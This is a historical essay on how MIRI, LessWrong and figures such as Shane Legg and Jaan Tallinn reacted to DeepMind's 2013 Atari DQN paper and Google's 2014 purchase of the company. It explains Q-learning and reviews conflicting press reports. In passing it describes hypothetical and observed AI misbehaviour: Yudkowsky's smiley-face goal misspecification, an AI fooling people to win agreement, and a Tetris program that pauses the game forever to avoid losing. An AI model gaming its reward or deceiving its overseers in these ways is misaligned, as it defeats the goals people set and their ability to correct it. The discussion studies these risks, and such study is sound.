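# How AI risk writers reacted to DeepMind's Atari results and its purchase by Google, 2013 to 2016

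## What DeepMind had shown and what Google bought

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. In December 2013 its researchers published a paper on a program that learned to play old Atari video games from the screen image and changes in the score. Google bought the company the next month. Press reports of the price ranged from $400 million to $650 million.

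Before either event, a small number of writers had claimed for years that advanced AI could be very dangerous. They were worried about general AI, or AGI, a hypothetical system that could do most intellectual tasks people can do, not only the ones it was built for. They thought someone might build such a system before anyone knew how to give it goals that were good for people. So they had a particular reason to care whether a new result was a step toward AGI or just a clever program for one kind of job.

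### The writers and the record they left

Much of the debate took place on LessWrong, a public discussion forum founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, called the Singularity Institute until early 2013. MIRI studied what it called Friendly AI, meaning a very capable AI whose designers have made sure from the start that its goals are good for people. Its academic counterpart was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. These groups overlapped a good deal, and FHI hosted one of MIRI's research workshops in November 2013.

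They were also tiny. According to the research instalment of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, a series of posts by its executive director Luke Muehlhauser, the institute ended that year with five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher. Its five workshops in 2013 drew 35 researchers, who mostly worked on mathematical logic and decision theory (for instance, on how a program that rewrites its own code could trust the new version). Of the 15 participants with a doctorate, nine had it in mathematics and four in computer science. MIRI's view of a neural network result in early 2014 was therefore the view of a handful of people, most of whom worked on other subjects.

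Nearly all of the surviving evidence is what they published: LessWrong posts and comments, MIRI's blog and newsletter, and notes or transcripts of conversations. The conversations are a larger part than one might guess, since MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) lists 54 expert interviews among that year's output.

A lot of the talk happened elsewhere, though. MIRI describes a process in which Yudkowsky first set out a research problem in a Facebook group, and other people later turned it into readable LessWrong posts. Much of the decision theory work ran through a mailing list. Yudkowsky gave a talk at MIT in October 2013 that nobody recorded. The operations instalment of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2013) mentions that the board received a monthly update as a PDF. These examples don't concern DeepMind, but they suggest where people could have discussed it without leaving a public trace. A well-known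 risk writer who published nothing on the Atari paper in some month may still have had a view of it. A LessWrong comment is good evidence of what its writer thought but rather weak evidence of what the forum's readers thought, because many of them never posted.

### How the Atari program learned

Reinforcement learning means training a program by trial and error, without showing it the right moves, to choose actions that bring more of a numerical reward. In an Atari game, the reward is the change in the score. A good move may not raise the score until hundreds or thousands of time steps later, which makes it hard to tell which of the program's many moves led to the increase.

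One old way to handle the delay is to estimate a Q-value for each action in each situation. The Q-value is the total future reward the program can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. A program that knew all the true Q-values could play as well as possible by always picking the action with the highest one.

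The true Q-values also satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the Q-value of an action equals its immediate reward plus γ times the best Q-value available in the situation it leads to, averaged over the possible outcomes if the game involves chance. Learning methods use this equation to correct a program's estimate for one moment by comparing it with the estimate for the next, without waiting for the game to end.

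For a very small game a program could keep the estimates in a table. That is hopeless for Atari, where almost every screen is new and a table entry for one screen tells the program nothing about a similar one. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural network in place of the table. A neural network is a program made of many simple weighted units, and training consists of adjusting the weights to fit data; "deep" means that it has many layers. They called their system a deep Q-network, or DQN. It runs in a loop:

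1. The program takes the last four frames from the screen, converts them to grey, shrinks and crops each to 84 by 84 pixels, and stacks them. A single frame would not reveal which way a ball is moving.
2. The network turns the stack into one number for each available joystick action, which is its estimate of that action's Q-value. The games had between 4 and 18 actions, and a single pass through the network gives the estimates for all of them.
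3. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes takes a random one, so that it keeps trying things. Random moves make up all of its play at the start and a tenth of it after the first million frames.
4. The game returns a reward and a new frame. The program stores the whole experience (the situation, the action, the reward, the next situation) in a memory that holds the most recent million frames.
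5. The program draws 32 stored experiences at random, works out for each what the estimate should have been, and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the squared error.

The "should have been" in the last step is the target, and it comes straight from the Bellman equation:

target = r + γ × max Q(next state, action)

Here r is the reward the program received, and "max" picks the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state. Mnih and colleagues give no value for γ, so this example uses 0.99. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Suppose the program moves the paddle left while the ball is in the air. No brick breaks, so r = 0. The network had estimated the value of moving left at 1.5, and its best estimate in the next state is 2.0. The target is then 0 + 0.99 × 2.0 = 1.98. The error is 1.98 − 1.5 = 0.48, and its square is about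 0.23. Training changes the weights a little to shrink this square, so the next time a similar position comes up, the estimate for moving left will be somewhat above 1.5.

The score did not change in that step, but the estimate still rose because the position after the move had a higher estimated value than the network had predicted. Repeated over millions of experiences, these updates pass credit for a broken brick back to the paddle movements that led to it. If the move had ended the game, the target would have been 0 because there would have been no future reward to add, and the estimate would have dropped.

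But the target is partly a guess, because the 2.0 came from the same network. It therefore shifts as the network changes, unlike in ordinary supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with fixed correct answers. Researchers had known since the 1990s that this could cause trouble. Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon had reached a superhuman level at backgammon with a small neural network and a similar learning rule, but attempts to apply the same method to chess, Go and checkers did much worse, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case. Theorists then showed that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, meaning that its estimates grow without limit instead of settling. Most of the field moved to simpler, linear estimates with better guarantees.

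The random draw from memory, called experience replay, was DeepMind's main remedy. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a network that trains on them in order learns from very unbalanced data. Mnih and colleagues give the example of a program that currently rates moving left as its best move. All its new data then comes from the left side of the screen, which can feed back into its estimates and leave it stuck. Mixing in old experience balances the data and lets the program use each experience many times. The team saw no divergence in any of its experiments, but acknowledged that it had no proof that divergence could not happen.

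Hardly any of these parts were new. Long-Ji Lin had described experience replay in 1993. Martin Riedmiller, one of the paper's co-authors, had published a method in 2005 that trained a network on the same kind of squared error. He and Sascha Lange later applied it to control tasks with camera images, after a separate stage of training that compressed the images. DeepMind's contribution was to get a single network to learn joystick moves directly from raw pixels, using the reward to train every layer.

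### What the scores showed

Mnih and colleagues tested the system on seven games, using the same architecture and learning algorithm for all of them. The settings were also the same, except that the program acted on every third frame in Space Invaders instead of every fourth, because the blinking lasers were invisible at the usual interval. The table gives average scores. The "best earlier learner" is the better of two previous reinforcement learning methods, which both relied on linear estimates and on visual features people had designed for Atari games. The last column is calculated by dividing one score by another.

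| Game | Random play | Best earlier learner | DQN | Human expert | DQN as share of human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 | 542% |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 | (higher) |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 55% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 | 16% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

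According to the paper, DQN beat all previous approaches on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. It outscored the earlier learners on all seven, but on Space Invaders it lost to a different type of program, an evolutionary method that bred a separate network for each game. The best version of that method, which had help from a hand-built object detector, scored 1,720 in its best single game, against 1,075 for DQN's best. The evolutionary method tended to find one fixed sequence of moves that exploited a weakness in the game, whereas DQN had to cope with a random move 5% of the time even during testing. I think that makes DQN's scores more impressive if the question is whether a program can really play.

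The human comparison is weaker than it sounds. The human scores are one expert player's median after about two hours with each game, while DQN trained on 10 million frames per game. That is about 46 hours of play at the console's 60 frames a second, or roughly four times as much if the count covers only the frames on which the program chose an action. Mnih and colleagues also describe the Beam Rider result as close to human performance, which is generous for 55% of the expert's score.

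But learning to play from pixels was a real advance. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still counts it as a major achievement because DQN used no hand-crafted features. The designers of earlier learning programs had subtracted the background and fed in each of the 128 screen colours separately, which in many Atari games comes close to labelling the objects. DQN had to learn to detect objects on its own. One plot in the paper shows DQN's value estimates over a few seconds of Seaquest, a submarine game. The predicted value jumps when an enemy appears at the edge of the screen, peaks just before the torpedo hits, and falls back once the enemy is gone.

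For anyone asking about general AI, two gaps in the results matter more than the scores. The paper contains no test of whether a network that had mastered one game would learn another faster. DeepMind also used one learning method for all seven games but trained a separate network for each, starting from random weights, so each network could play only the game it had trained on. A reader who thinks the hard part of general AI is finding a learning method that works across many tasks without retuning would see partial progress here, while one who expects general AI to carry knowledge from one task to the next would see no sign of that in the paper.

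The other gap is long-term planning. DQN did worst against the human on Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which Mnih and colleagues attributed to the need for strategies that extend over long stretches of time. DQN builds no model of the game and does not work through the consequences of a sequence of moves; it only estimates the value of each possible next move. Discounting may not help either. With γ at the illustrative 0.99 and 15 decisions a second, a reward one minute away counts for about a ten-thousandth of its original value. Using the same settings for every game also had a drawback. Because scores differ hugely in scale from game to game, the team counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1 during training, so the program could not distinguish large rewards from small ones.

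Outside researchers connected the paper with general AI at the time. Four members of a computational neuroscience group at the University of Tartu, who were trying to rebuild the system as open source, explained it for lay readers in Robohub's *Artificial General Intelligence that plays Atari video games* (2014). Despite the title, they thought it was only a small step toward AGI, perhaps a very small one, and accepted that one might deny that the system "understands" what it is doing. They were impressed by the range of problems it could learn to solve without hints from its programmers. DeepMind extended the method to 49 games in a 2015 paper, but only the results from the first seven were available during the week of the sale.

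### The sale

Gannes (2014) broke the news on Sunday 26 January 2014 in *Google to Buy Artificial Intelligence Startup DeepMind for $400M*, on the technology site Re/code. Google confirmed the purchase to her but not the price. Her sources described the deal as largely a purchase of talent and said that Google's chief executive, Larry Page, had led it himself. Three hours later, Amir Efrati of The Information reported that Google was paying more than $500 million, had beaten Facebook to the company, and had agreed to set up an ethics board.

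The legal handover seems to have come slightly earlier. *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, the company's entry in the UK register at Companies House, shows that Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman left the board on Friday 24 January, along with the investors' directors, who included the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn. A new director, whose listed address is Google's headquarters in California, joined the same day.

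Nobody publicly established the price. The Reuters story, *Google to buy artificial intelligence company DeepMind* (Oreskovic and Roumeliotis, 2014), noted that Re/code had not disclosed its source for the $400 million figure. AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) gave a range of $400 million to $500 million. The Guardian's *Google acquires UK artificial intelligence startup Deepmind* (2014) first gave "a reported $400m (£242m)" but corrected it the same day to £400 million, or $650 million. City AM's *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* also gives the figure in pounds. The same number in two currencies suggests that somebody confused dollars and pounds. Efrati's "more than $500 million" is consistent with £400 million but not with $400 million. This makes the higher price more likely, but only slightly, because none of these reports cites a document.

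Reports also conflict about Facebook. They agree that it was interested in buying DeepMind but give different dates. ETCentric's *Deep Learning* quotes The Information as saying that Facebook had been in "serious acquisition talks" with DeepMind in late 2013. The Guardian, citing Forbes, says Facebook failed to buy the company in December 2012. One of the dates may be a mistake, and the later one fits better with the story of two firms bidding against each other.

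DeepMind had no significant product when Google bought it. Its website was a single page, on which the company said it built "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms" for simulations, e-commerce and games. ETCentric cites Re/code's estimate that DeepMind had at least 50 staff, so even the lowest reported price came to up to $8 million per employee. The team was to stay in London and report to Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer. City AM mentioned Google's search engine as one possible use for its work.

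Press accounts of the research gave little detail and were sometimes wrong. City AM reported that DeepMind had used games "like Pong and Space Invaders" for an algorithm that beat humans, but DQN had scored about a sixth of the human result on Space Invaders. The December paper was almost the only reliable source. Eight months after the sale, the Tartu researchers wrote on Robohub that they knew almost nothing else about the company.

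## What risk writers thought of DeepMind and neural networks before the sale

The Tartu researchers were outsiders, but a few people in the AI risk circle had inside knowledge of DeepMind. Shane Legg, one of its founders, had warned about advanced AI before the company existed. Jaan Tallinn, who sat on its board until the sale, had spent weeks in 2011 defending the Singularity Institute (as MIRI then called itself) to a sceptical charity evaluator. These ties don't show that MIRI's staff thought highly of DeepMind's methods, or thought about them at all. The best evidence of the staff's views is a long conversation from October 2013 in which nobody mentions DeepMind.

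### Shane Legg's quarrel with the Singularity Institute

Before DeepMind, Legg took his doctorate at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, and held a post at a computational neuroscience unit of University College London, according to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. He wrote his 2008 thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, and won a $10,000 prize that carried the Singularity Institute's name. In Despres's *Interview with Shane Legg*, an undated text on a fan wiki and so a weak source, Legg lists among his interests neural networks, the safety of advanced AI and temporal difference learning, the family of methods that DQN belongs to.

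In 2009 Legg criticised the Institute on his blog. From outside, he had the impression that it thought AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working toward a provably correct design, could produce anything safe. He thought that betting on one horse, "and a highly constrained horse at that", would almost certainly fail. He proposed something closer to a venture capital firm for AGI, which would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and take on new ones, while general ideas about safety developed in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the work would shift to making its design as safe as possible.

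Another critic of the Institute, Goertzel (2010), gave a similar summary in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, where he set out the argument he thought its staff relied on. If someone builds an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly architecture, it will probably improve itself very fast (a "hard takeoff") and probably become a superhuman system whose goals leave no room for people, because most possible minds do not share human values. Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI, accepted the reasoning but not the premises. The Institute also acted less strictly than the argument would suggest. Goertzel recalled on the IEET website that in 2008 the Institute had helped to provide the first money for OpenCog, his own open-source AGI project.

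Legg's plan depends on there being a period when a design is visibly on its way to AGI and people can still change it enough to make it safe. If that period is very short, or if nobody can repair an unsafe design so late, the single careful project looks much more sensible.

Even so, Legg did not think the danger was small. On Halloween 2009 he spoke to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. Wood (2009) reported in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* that the last of Legg's 43 slides, titled "the Halloween Scenario", presented a vision of the early 2020s.

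Legg gave a fuller account in 2011, a year after DeepMind's founding, in reply to questions about AI risk from Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong user. Kruel put similar questions to many people between 2011 and 2013, and *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) collects the answers. Kruel introduced Legg as a researcher on theoretical models of very intelligent machines and didn't mention DeepMind.

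Legg told him that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He expected the people who understood a human-level system, more than the system itself, to scale it up well beyond human ability. He thought the machine would then probably improve itself, perhaps very fast, although theoretical limits might stop it. He thought too few people were aware of the risk, but he also feared that if mainstream researchers began to worry only late, companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. Journalists repeated some of these remarks after the sale.

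Kruel also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before they solved general AI. Legg saw a chicken and egg problem, because researchers didn't agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so they could hardly make one safe. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying early, but an abstract analysis would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of general AI. One reader objected in the comments that seeking such an understanding is different from building a general AI. The reader suggested that people could study a whole space of designs, check that it was safe, and only then explore inside it.

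Legg expected human-level AI early, giving it a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, provided that there was no global catastrophe. In the same year, Tallinn said only that the chance was "at least 10%" within two decades. On 31 December 2011, Legg repeated his forecast of 2028 and said he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and could solve simple problems it hadn't met before.

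At the end, Kruel asked Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, for a milestone after which he would expect human-level AI within five years. Legg found this difficult but suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from a stream of perceptual input and transfer its understanding from one game to another. He thought "we'll be getting close" at that point. Two years later, DQN, the Atari paper's system, covered only seven games and transferred nothing between them. By Legg's standard, the result was on the path to AGI but well short of the milestone. He wrote his answer before the result existed, so he can't have fitted the milestone to it, though he presumably knew what kind of research his company was planning.

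### Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel

Tallinn told Edge that he and the founders of Skype sold their shares when eBay bought the company in 2005. People usually describe him as both a donor to MIRI and an investor in DeepMind. His seat on DeepMind's board is consistent with the investment. He has left a long record of his support for MIRI in his own words, though not necessarily of his donations.

The record exists because donors had started asking about the Institute. *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, mentions several requests for its opinion. In May and June 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who co-led GiveWell, debated the matter with Tallinn by telephone and then by email. In the text they released (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Tallinn credited the Institute above all with pointing out the problem of Friendly AI. He put the probability of people dying in an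 AGI disaster in double digits, and compared working on the problem to searching for a cure for one's own terminal disease.

Tallinn also told Karnofsky that the world needed a diversity of research teams and many more safety-conscious ones, whether commercial or not. He knew of between two and five. His view was quite close to Legg's. Dario Amodei, who joined the telephone call, suggested that a company such as Google or Facebook might soon produce insights that changed everyone's view of intelligent systems. Tallinn doubted this, except in Google's case, and said he would look to neuroscientists and AGI startups. He didn't name DeepMind, but he may well have had it in mind, since it was an AGI startup with a neuroscientist, Hassabis, among its founders.

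Most of the emails were about Oracle AI, an AI restricted to answering questions. Karnofsky had in mind something like Google Maps, which plans a route but doesn't drive the car. Tallinn thought this arrangement was unstable, because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried the AI for the best next action and carried it out.

Karnofsky's remarks on trial and error bear more directly on the Atari results. He accepted that a program could teach itself quickly in a simulated environment whose rules people fully understood, such as chess. He found it hard to imagine AGI arising this way, since that would seem to require a perfect simulation of the real world. He added that most useful superhuman programs had come from people who worked out the right algorithm themselves, and few from programs left to learn with only the rules, a goal and a simulated world. DQN learned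 without even being given the rules, but a person with Karnofsky's view could still have admired it as a fine example of trial and error in a simulator and seen no reason to expect AGI sooner.

DeepMind's founders reportedly got to know the technology investor Peter Thiel through the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference that the Singularity Institute hosted, but this story is unconfirmed. Circumstantial evidence makes it plausible. Goertzel, a regular speaker at the summit, praised the Institute on IEET for inviting people who strongly disagreed with it, and Tallinn planned to speak at the 2011 summit in New York.

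### The conversation of October 2013

Tallinn didn't persuade Karnofsky. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a LessWrong post, Karnofsky explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Institute to donors. On 27 October 2013 he met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to argue about their strategy. The other two participants were Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, also at Stanford. MIRI (2014) published the transcript on 13 January, a few weeks after the Atari paper and 13 days before the news of the sale.

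The transcript doesn't mention DeepMind or use the phrase "deep learning", although the five participants discuss neural networks, reinforcement learning and even video games. The absence of DeepMind is weaker evidence than it looks. The participants edited and paraphrased the recording, partly to protect the privacy of some content, and they might have cut a remark about a secretive startup. They also met before the Atari paper existed. The transcript does show how MIRI's two most prominent people thought about this type of system just before they had a famous example to react to.

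Muehlhauser explained why MIRI wanted to design for safety from the start. He said that engineers who write autopilot software choose a very different architecture from engineers who want to solve a problem with little effort, and that the same would be true of AGI. He thought the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms" (a kluge is a clumsy assembly of parts that works anyway). Someone who thought about safety from the beginning would build something else.

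His remark combines a forecast about what would work with a judgment about what would be safe, and people often confuse the two. Someone who believes that neural networks will lead to AGI, but that nobody will be able to make it safe, would see a success like DeepMind's as important and bad news, while a person who considers them a dead end could ignore it. Neither has much reason to work on neural networks, so MIRI's choice to study logic instead does not show that it expected them to fail. Muehlhauser, at least, seems to have expected machine learning to be part of the quickest route to AGI.

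### Whether neural networks could lead to AGI

Yudkowsky's opinion is less clear, and he was somewhat out of touch with the field. He recalled that people had once admired neural networks because they didn't understand them. When Steinhardt remarked that neural networks were still around, Yudkowsky replied, "They're still there but they lost, right?" Steinhardt answered that they were the hottest thing around.

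Yudkowsky then turned to deep belief networks, which researchers commonly trained one layer at a time. He regarded these as different and more respectable, while Steinhardt called them a new branding of neural networks. Yudkowsky argued that people could inspect the intermediate layers to see which categories the system was forming. He thought researchers had left behind the mystique of gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights. He and Steinhardt agreed that researchers now preferred systems with theoretical justifications and transparent internals. DQN doesn't fit this description well, since it relied on gradient descent and lacked a theoretical guarantee.

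The "lost" remark is limited evidence of Yudkowsky's view, because he put it as a question in conversation and showed elsewhere that he could imagine a neural network as a large step toward AGI. Amodei had asked him to suppose that somebody, probably Google, built a vision system within 10 or 20 years that was about as good as the human visual cortex. Yudkowsky first asked whether it was "neuromorphic", meaning that it worked the way the brain does. He found it very plausible that most parts of the cortex do more or less the same thing. If so, a system that had learned to see in the human way would probably be good at many other tasks too, whereas one built on another principle might be good only at vision. Amodei replied that nobody would know how human-like the method was until they had tried it on other problems.

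On this view, a perceptual success counts as progress toward AGI if the same method then works in other domains. The Atari paper tested this on a small scale. But Yudkowsky was concerned with abilities such as seeing, hearing and planning, and seven games on the same console cover very little of that range.

In the same conversation, Steinhardt also mentioned inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches an expert drive a car or play a video game and works out what goal would explain the expert's choices. Yudkowsky had not heard of it as a form of reinforcement learning and asked whether it was less general in practice than it sounded. Steinhardt conceded that in the driving example people had already sorted the terrain into types, such as smooth or slippery road, so the program only had to learn how much the driver cared about each.

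Yudkowsky's own example was *Super Mario Bros.* A player jumps on one creature, dodges another and eats a mushroom, all of which help the player to survive. To work that out, a program would have to form the concept of survival and identify it as the player's goal. Steinhardt pointed out that reinforcement learning programs had already played Super Mario. Yudkowsky agreed, but he meant a program with no prior information about video games that could watch someone play and infer that they wanted to survive or get a high score. DQN doesn't infer a player's goal, because it was given the score as its reward from the start.

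He also said commercial progress of this sort wouldn't impress him much, because he expected commercial AI to stay well below the human level of abstraction until a self-improving system's concepts suddenly became much more sophisticated. On that view, a better game player in 2013 would not reveal much about how far off that jump was. Steinhardt thought progress was more gradual, with programs already learning from increasingly indirect supervision because people wanted them to do things that were hard to specify by hand.

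### Whether an AI built from them could be safe

Amodei used his hypothetical Google vision system to argue against the idea of designing AI for safety from the ground up. Nobody builds perceptual systems with AGI safety in mind, he said, and nobody can see exactly what goes on inside them. Yet he doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because it contained one, since a capable AI could presumably understand the module and its limits. He asked at what level the goals of the whole system would start to matter if designers combined 80 such modules like Lego.

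Yudkowsky was more willing to make concessions about the parts of a system that form beliefs than about its policies, the learned rules it uses to choose actions. He had the most trouble with policies that could affect how a system modified itself. The table collects the cases he discussed across the MIRI transcript.

| Type of component | Yudkowsky's reaction |
|---|---|
| Vision learned by a well-understood statistical algorithm | Happy to attach it to a Friendly AI, though unsure how useful it would be |
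| Policy learning with present methods, not applied to self-modification | A little nervous about its effect on the outside world, but "basically fine" |
| An algorithm like the brain's motor control, used to steer the AI's own thinking | Considerably more nervous |
| A "goop" of evolving programs that nobody understands | Much more nervous |
| Policies that mutate in simulation and govern self-modification | Perhaps usable after another 50 years of research |
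| Present algorithms on a computer the size of the moon | Much more worried |

DQN doesn't fit perfectly on either side of this line. It seems to form beliefs, because its Q-values are predictions, but those values directly determine each move, so in practice the network is a policy. It also has no access to its own code. By the criteria Yudkowsky gave in October, it was therefore present-day policy learning, and "basically fine". The evolutionary method that beat DQN on Space Invaders comes closer to the process he disliked, since it bred networks and kept those that scored best, but it did not govern any self-modification either.

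Yudkowsky's approval covered the algorithms of the time at the level of power they then had. The real disagreement was over whether the same kind of learning would stay safe as it became stronger, and most of it concerned what he called context change. If programmers try a policy 10,000 times in simulation, find that it always works, and then use it in the real world, it may still fail, because the real case doesn't come from the same distribution as the tests. Yudkowsky was content with statistics where trials really are independent and alike. If 1,000 such trials have all gone well and nobody knows anything else about the process, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one fails at 1/(1,000 + 2), just under 0.1%. He accepted that kind of estimate, but not for a system that had become far more intelligent than its makers since the trials. DeepMind tested each network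 on the game that network had trained on, so its tests don't bear on this problem.

To show what could go wrong, Yudkowsky described an AI that makes people happy because that is its only way to get them to smile. Once it can produce smiles directly, it covers everything with smiley faces, and nobody is happy. Steinhardt called this an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI. Amodei thought it must have a very brittle model of the world, and that if it couldn't tell happiness from a smiley face, it would fail at many other things long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that it could tell them apart perfectly well, and that the programmers had misunderstood what it was doing because they could judge it only by its good behaviour so far.

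The example was several years old and came from an argument about learning methods. Bill Hibbard had proposed training an AI to recognise human happiness. In an email exchange quoted in Hibbard (2006), Yudkowsky called the difficulty "general to supervised learning and reinforcement", and Hibbard denied that Yudkowsky had shown any general problem. *Magical Categories* quotes another reply, in which Hibbard argued that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any person and would not be fooled by tiny pictures of smiling faces. Steinhardt and Amodei later argued much the same. Yudkowsky's worry about reinforcement learning therefore applied to any system that people trained on examples or rewards and judged by its behaviour, not just to DeepMind's systems or neural networks.

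He gave a reason for treating goals differently from beliefs. If an AI comes to believe that things fall upward, its predictions fail and the healthy parts of the system can detect the error, or as he put it, "Reality bites back". If 10% of its goals change, no prediction fails, so the system can't use the other 90% to detect that anything is wrong. Steinhardt thought that a system good at predicting people would have to form a concept of what they actually wanted, even if it was only one of a thousand concepts, but he granted that nothing would connect that concept to the system's actions. Yudkowsky doubted that the system would even form the concept, because an AI with other aims would mainly need to know how to get people to agree with it, by fooling them if necessary.

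Amodei suggested that an AI trained in a virtual world, perhaps for some kind of game, might break out of it with basic misunderstandings of how everything else worked, which sounds a lot like a worry about Atari. Yudkowsky said, "That doesn't sound like a very world-ending AI." Amodei took this as support for his own side. He suggested that many potentially dangerous systems might make that sort of mistake first, so being safe and working properly would tend to go together. Yudkowsky thought that an AI has to work in order to be safe, but that it could work without being safe.

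Steinhardt had a more practical objection to building safety in from the ground up. He thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later in development they could add it. Adding it at the beginning would need the least technical work but a lot of outreach, because someone would have to persuade the builders to start again in a different way. He also thought MIRI relied too much on proof and trusted statistical methods too little. Karnofsky went further and wanted to leave much of the problem until researchers had a more advanced AI to experiment on.

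Yudkowsky's answer is the closest thing in the transcript to a judgment of systems like DeepMind's. In his view, a designer who starts with a Friendly AI (FAI) architecture will find many places in it where any effective method will do, so a learned vision module could go there. A designer who starts with whatever works and tries to add the Friendly architecture afterwards is in a much worse position. He said one could reuse individual pieces of a big conglomerate AI, but probably couldn't "slide FAI on top" of the whole. This contradicts the last step of Legg's 2009 plan, in which people make the leading team's design safe once it is already making progress.

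Amodei thought the crux was transparency, meaning how well people would be able to see what a system was doing and why. Yudkowsky agreed that if Friendly AI turned out easier than he expected, transparency would be the reason, but he wasn't hopeful. He thought AI researchers had historically found algorithms that worked before trying to interpret them, and when interpretation proved hard, they gave up and used the algorithms anyway. Asked which methods he meant, he named reinforcement learning and neural networks. Steinhardt thought finding algorithms that worked and interpreting them went together much more than Yudkowsky suggested, since people have to understand a program to some extent to debug it.

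The group also disagreed about whom MIRI should talk to. Karnofsky wanted it to spend more time with Steinhardt's colleagues, who worked on AI, and less with whichever academics took an interest. Muehlhauser said that engaging academics was already a large part of his job. Yudkowsky pointed to his recent talk at MIT, but he had never held out much hope of approaching "a random AGI project 30 years from now" with results that would make its AI safe. He thought the project would need to have worked with far more concern from the start than he saw in any AI project at the time.

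## The LessWrong discussion in the week of the purchase

When MIRI published that transcript on 13 January 2014, the Atari paper had been public for more than three weeks, but LessWrong's users had hardly reacted to it. No post had DeepMind, Atari or neural networks in its title from 21 December to 5 January, from 9 to 16 January, or from 19 January to the day of the sale, which together make up most of the time between the paper and the purchase. The only post with "reinforcement learning" in its title was about how distant future events feel to a person.

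LessWrong users were interested in AI. They left 101 comments on a 1 January post about whether strong AI might be impossible, and 63 on a 16 January post in support of the view that the first AI probably wouldn't be very smart. So the null result suggests that few users, if any, thought the Atari paper deserved its own discussion. It is much weaker evidence that nobody mentioned the paper in passing, because users could do that in the forum's open threads.

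There is one possible trace of such a remark, an open-thread comment from 12 January that links to *NES-game playing AI [video link and AI-boxing-related comment]*, a 2013 LessWrong post about a program by Tom Murphy that played Nintendo games. The Atari paper would have been a natural reason to bring up the older program, but the link alone doesn't show that it was.

Murphy's program analysed a person's play, looking for numbers in the console's memory that went up as the player made progress, and then searched for moves that would raise them further. In Tetris it collected the few points for stacking blocks, and paused the game forever just before it lost. Commenters in 2013 took this mainly as a lesson about goals. One thought it was an answer to people who insist that their own AI would never do anything so stupid. Another asked whether it counted as Friendly AI research, since the program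 inferred its objective from human behaviour, which is roughly what Yudkowsky wanted from his Super Mario example a few months later. LessWrong readers could therefore find a game-playing program relevant to AI safety without treating it as a sign that AGI was near.

Elsewhere, people were already discussing DeepMind's result. On 27 December, KentuckyFC described it on the technology site Slashdot in *Neural Net Learns Breakout By Watching It On Screen, Then Beats Humans*, which drew 138 comments. The writer behind Gwern.net, who also took part in LessWrong's media threads, listed the paper without comment among the technology links in *January 2014 News* (2014). The newsletter has no exact date, so even this link may have been added after the sale.

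### How much attention the sale received

The main LessWrong discussion began on Monday 27 January, the day after Re/code's story, with a short post titled *Google may be trying to take over the world*. The table compares it with other posts of that month. The totals include any later votes and comments.

| Date (2014) | Subject of the post | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Whether strong AI might be impossible | 11 | 101 |
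| 15 January | Results of MIRI's December workshop | 73 | 43 |
| 16 January | Why the first AI probably won't be very smart | −2 | 63 |
| 19 January | Results of the forum's 2013 survey | 112 | 560 |
| 21 January | Whether rationalists are less credulous | 111 | 287 |
| 25 January | Open thread | 12 | 318 |
| 27 January | Google's purchase of DeepMind | 33 | 133 |
| 27 January | Scepticism about probability | −10 | 129 |

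Users published 50 posts between 19 January and the morning of 27 January. Four of them received more comments than the DeepMind post, and eight received more points. The discussion was lively but not exceptional for the forum, since a post about scepticism toward probability got almost as many comments on the same day. MIRI's workshop results got more than twice as many points as the DeepMind post, but a third as many comments. Points are a poor measure of importance, though, because users also gave them for jokes, useful advice and good writing.

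Judging by the number of comments, LessWrong's users also seem to have been far more interested in the purchase than in the Atari result. A month earlier, Slashdot's readers had posted roughly as many comments on the paper as LessWrong's users did on the purchase.

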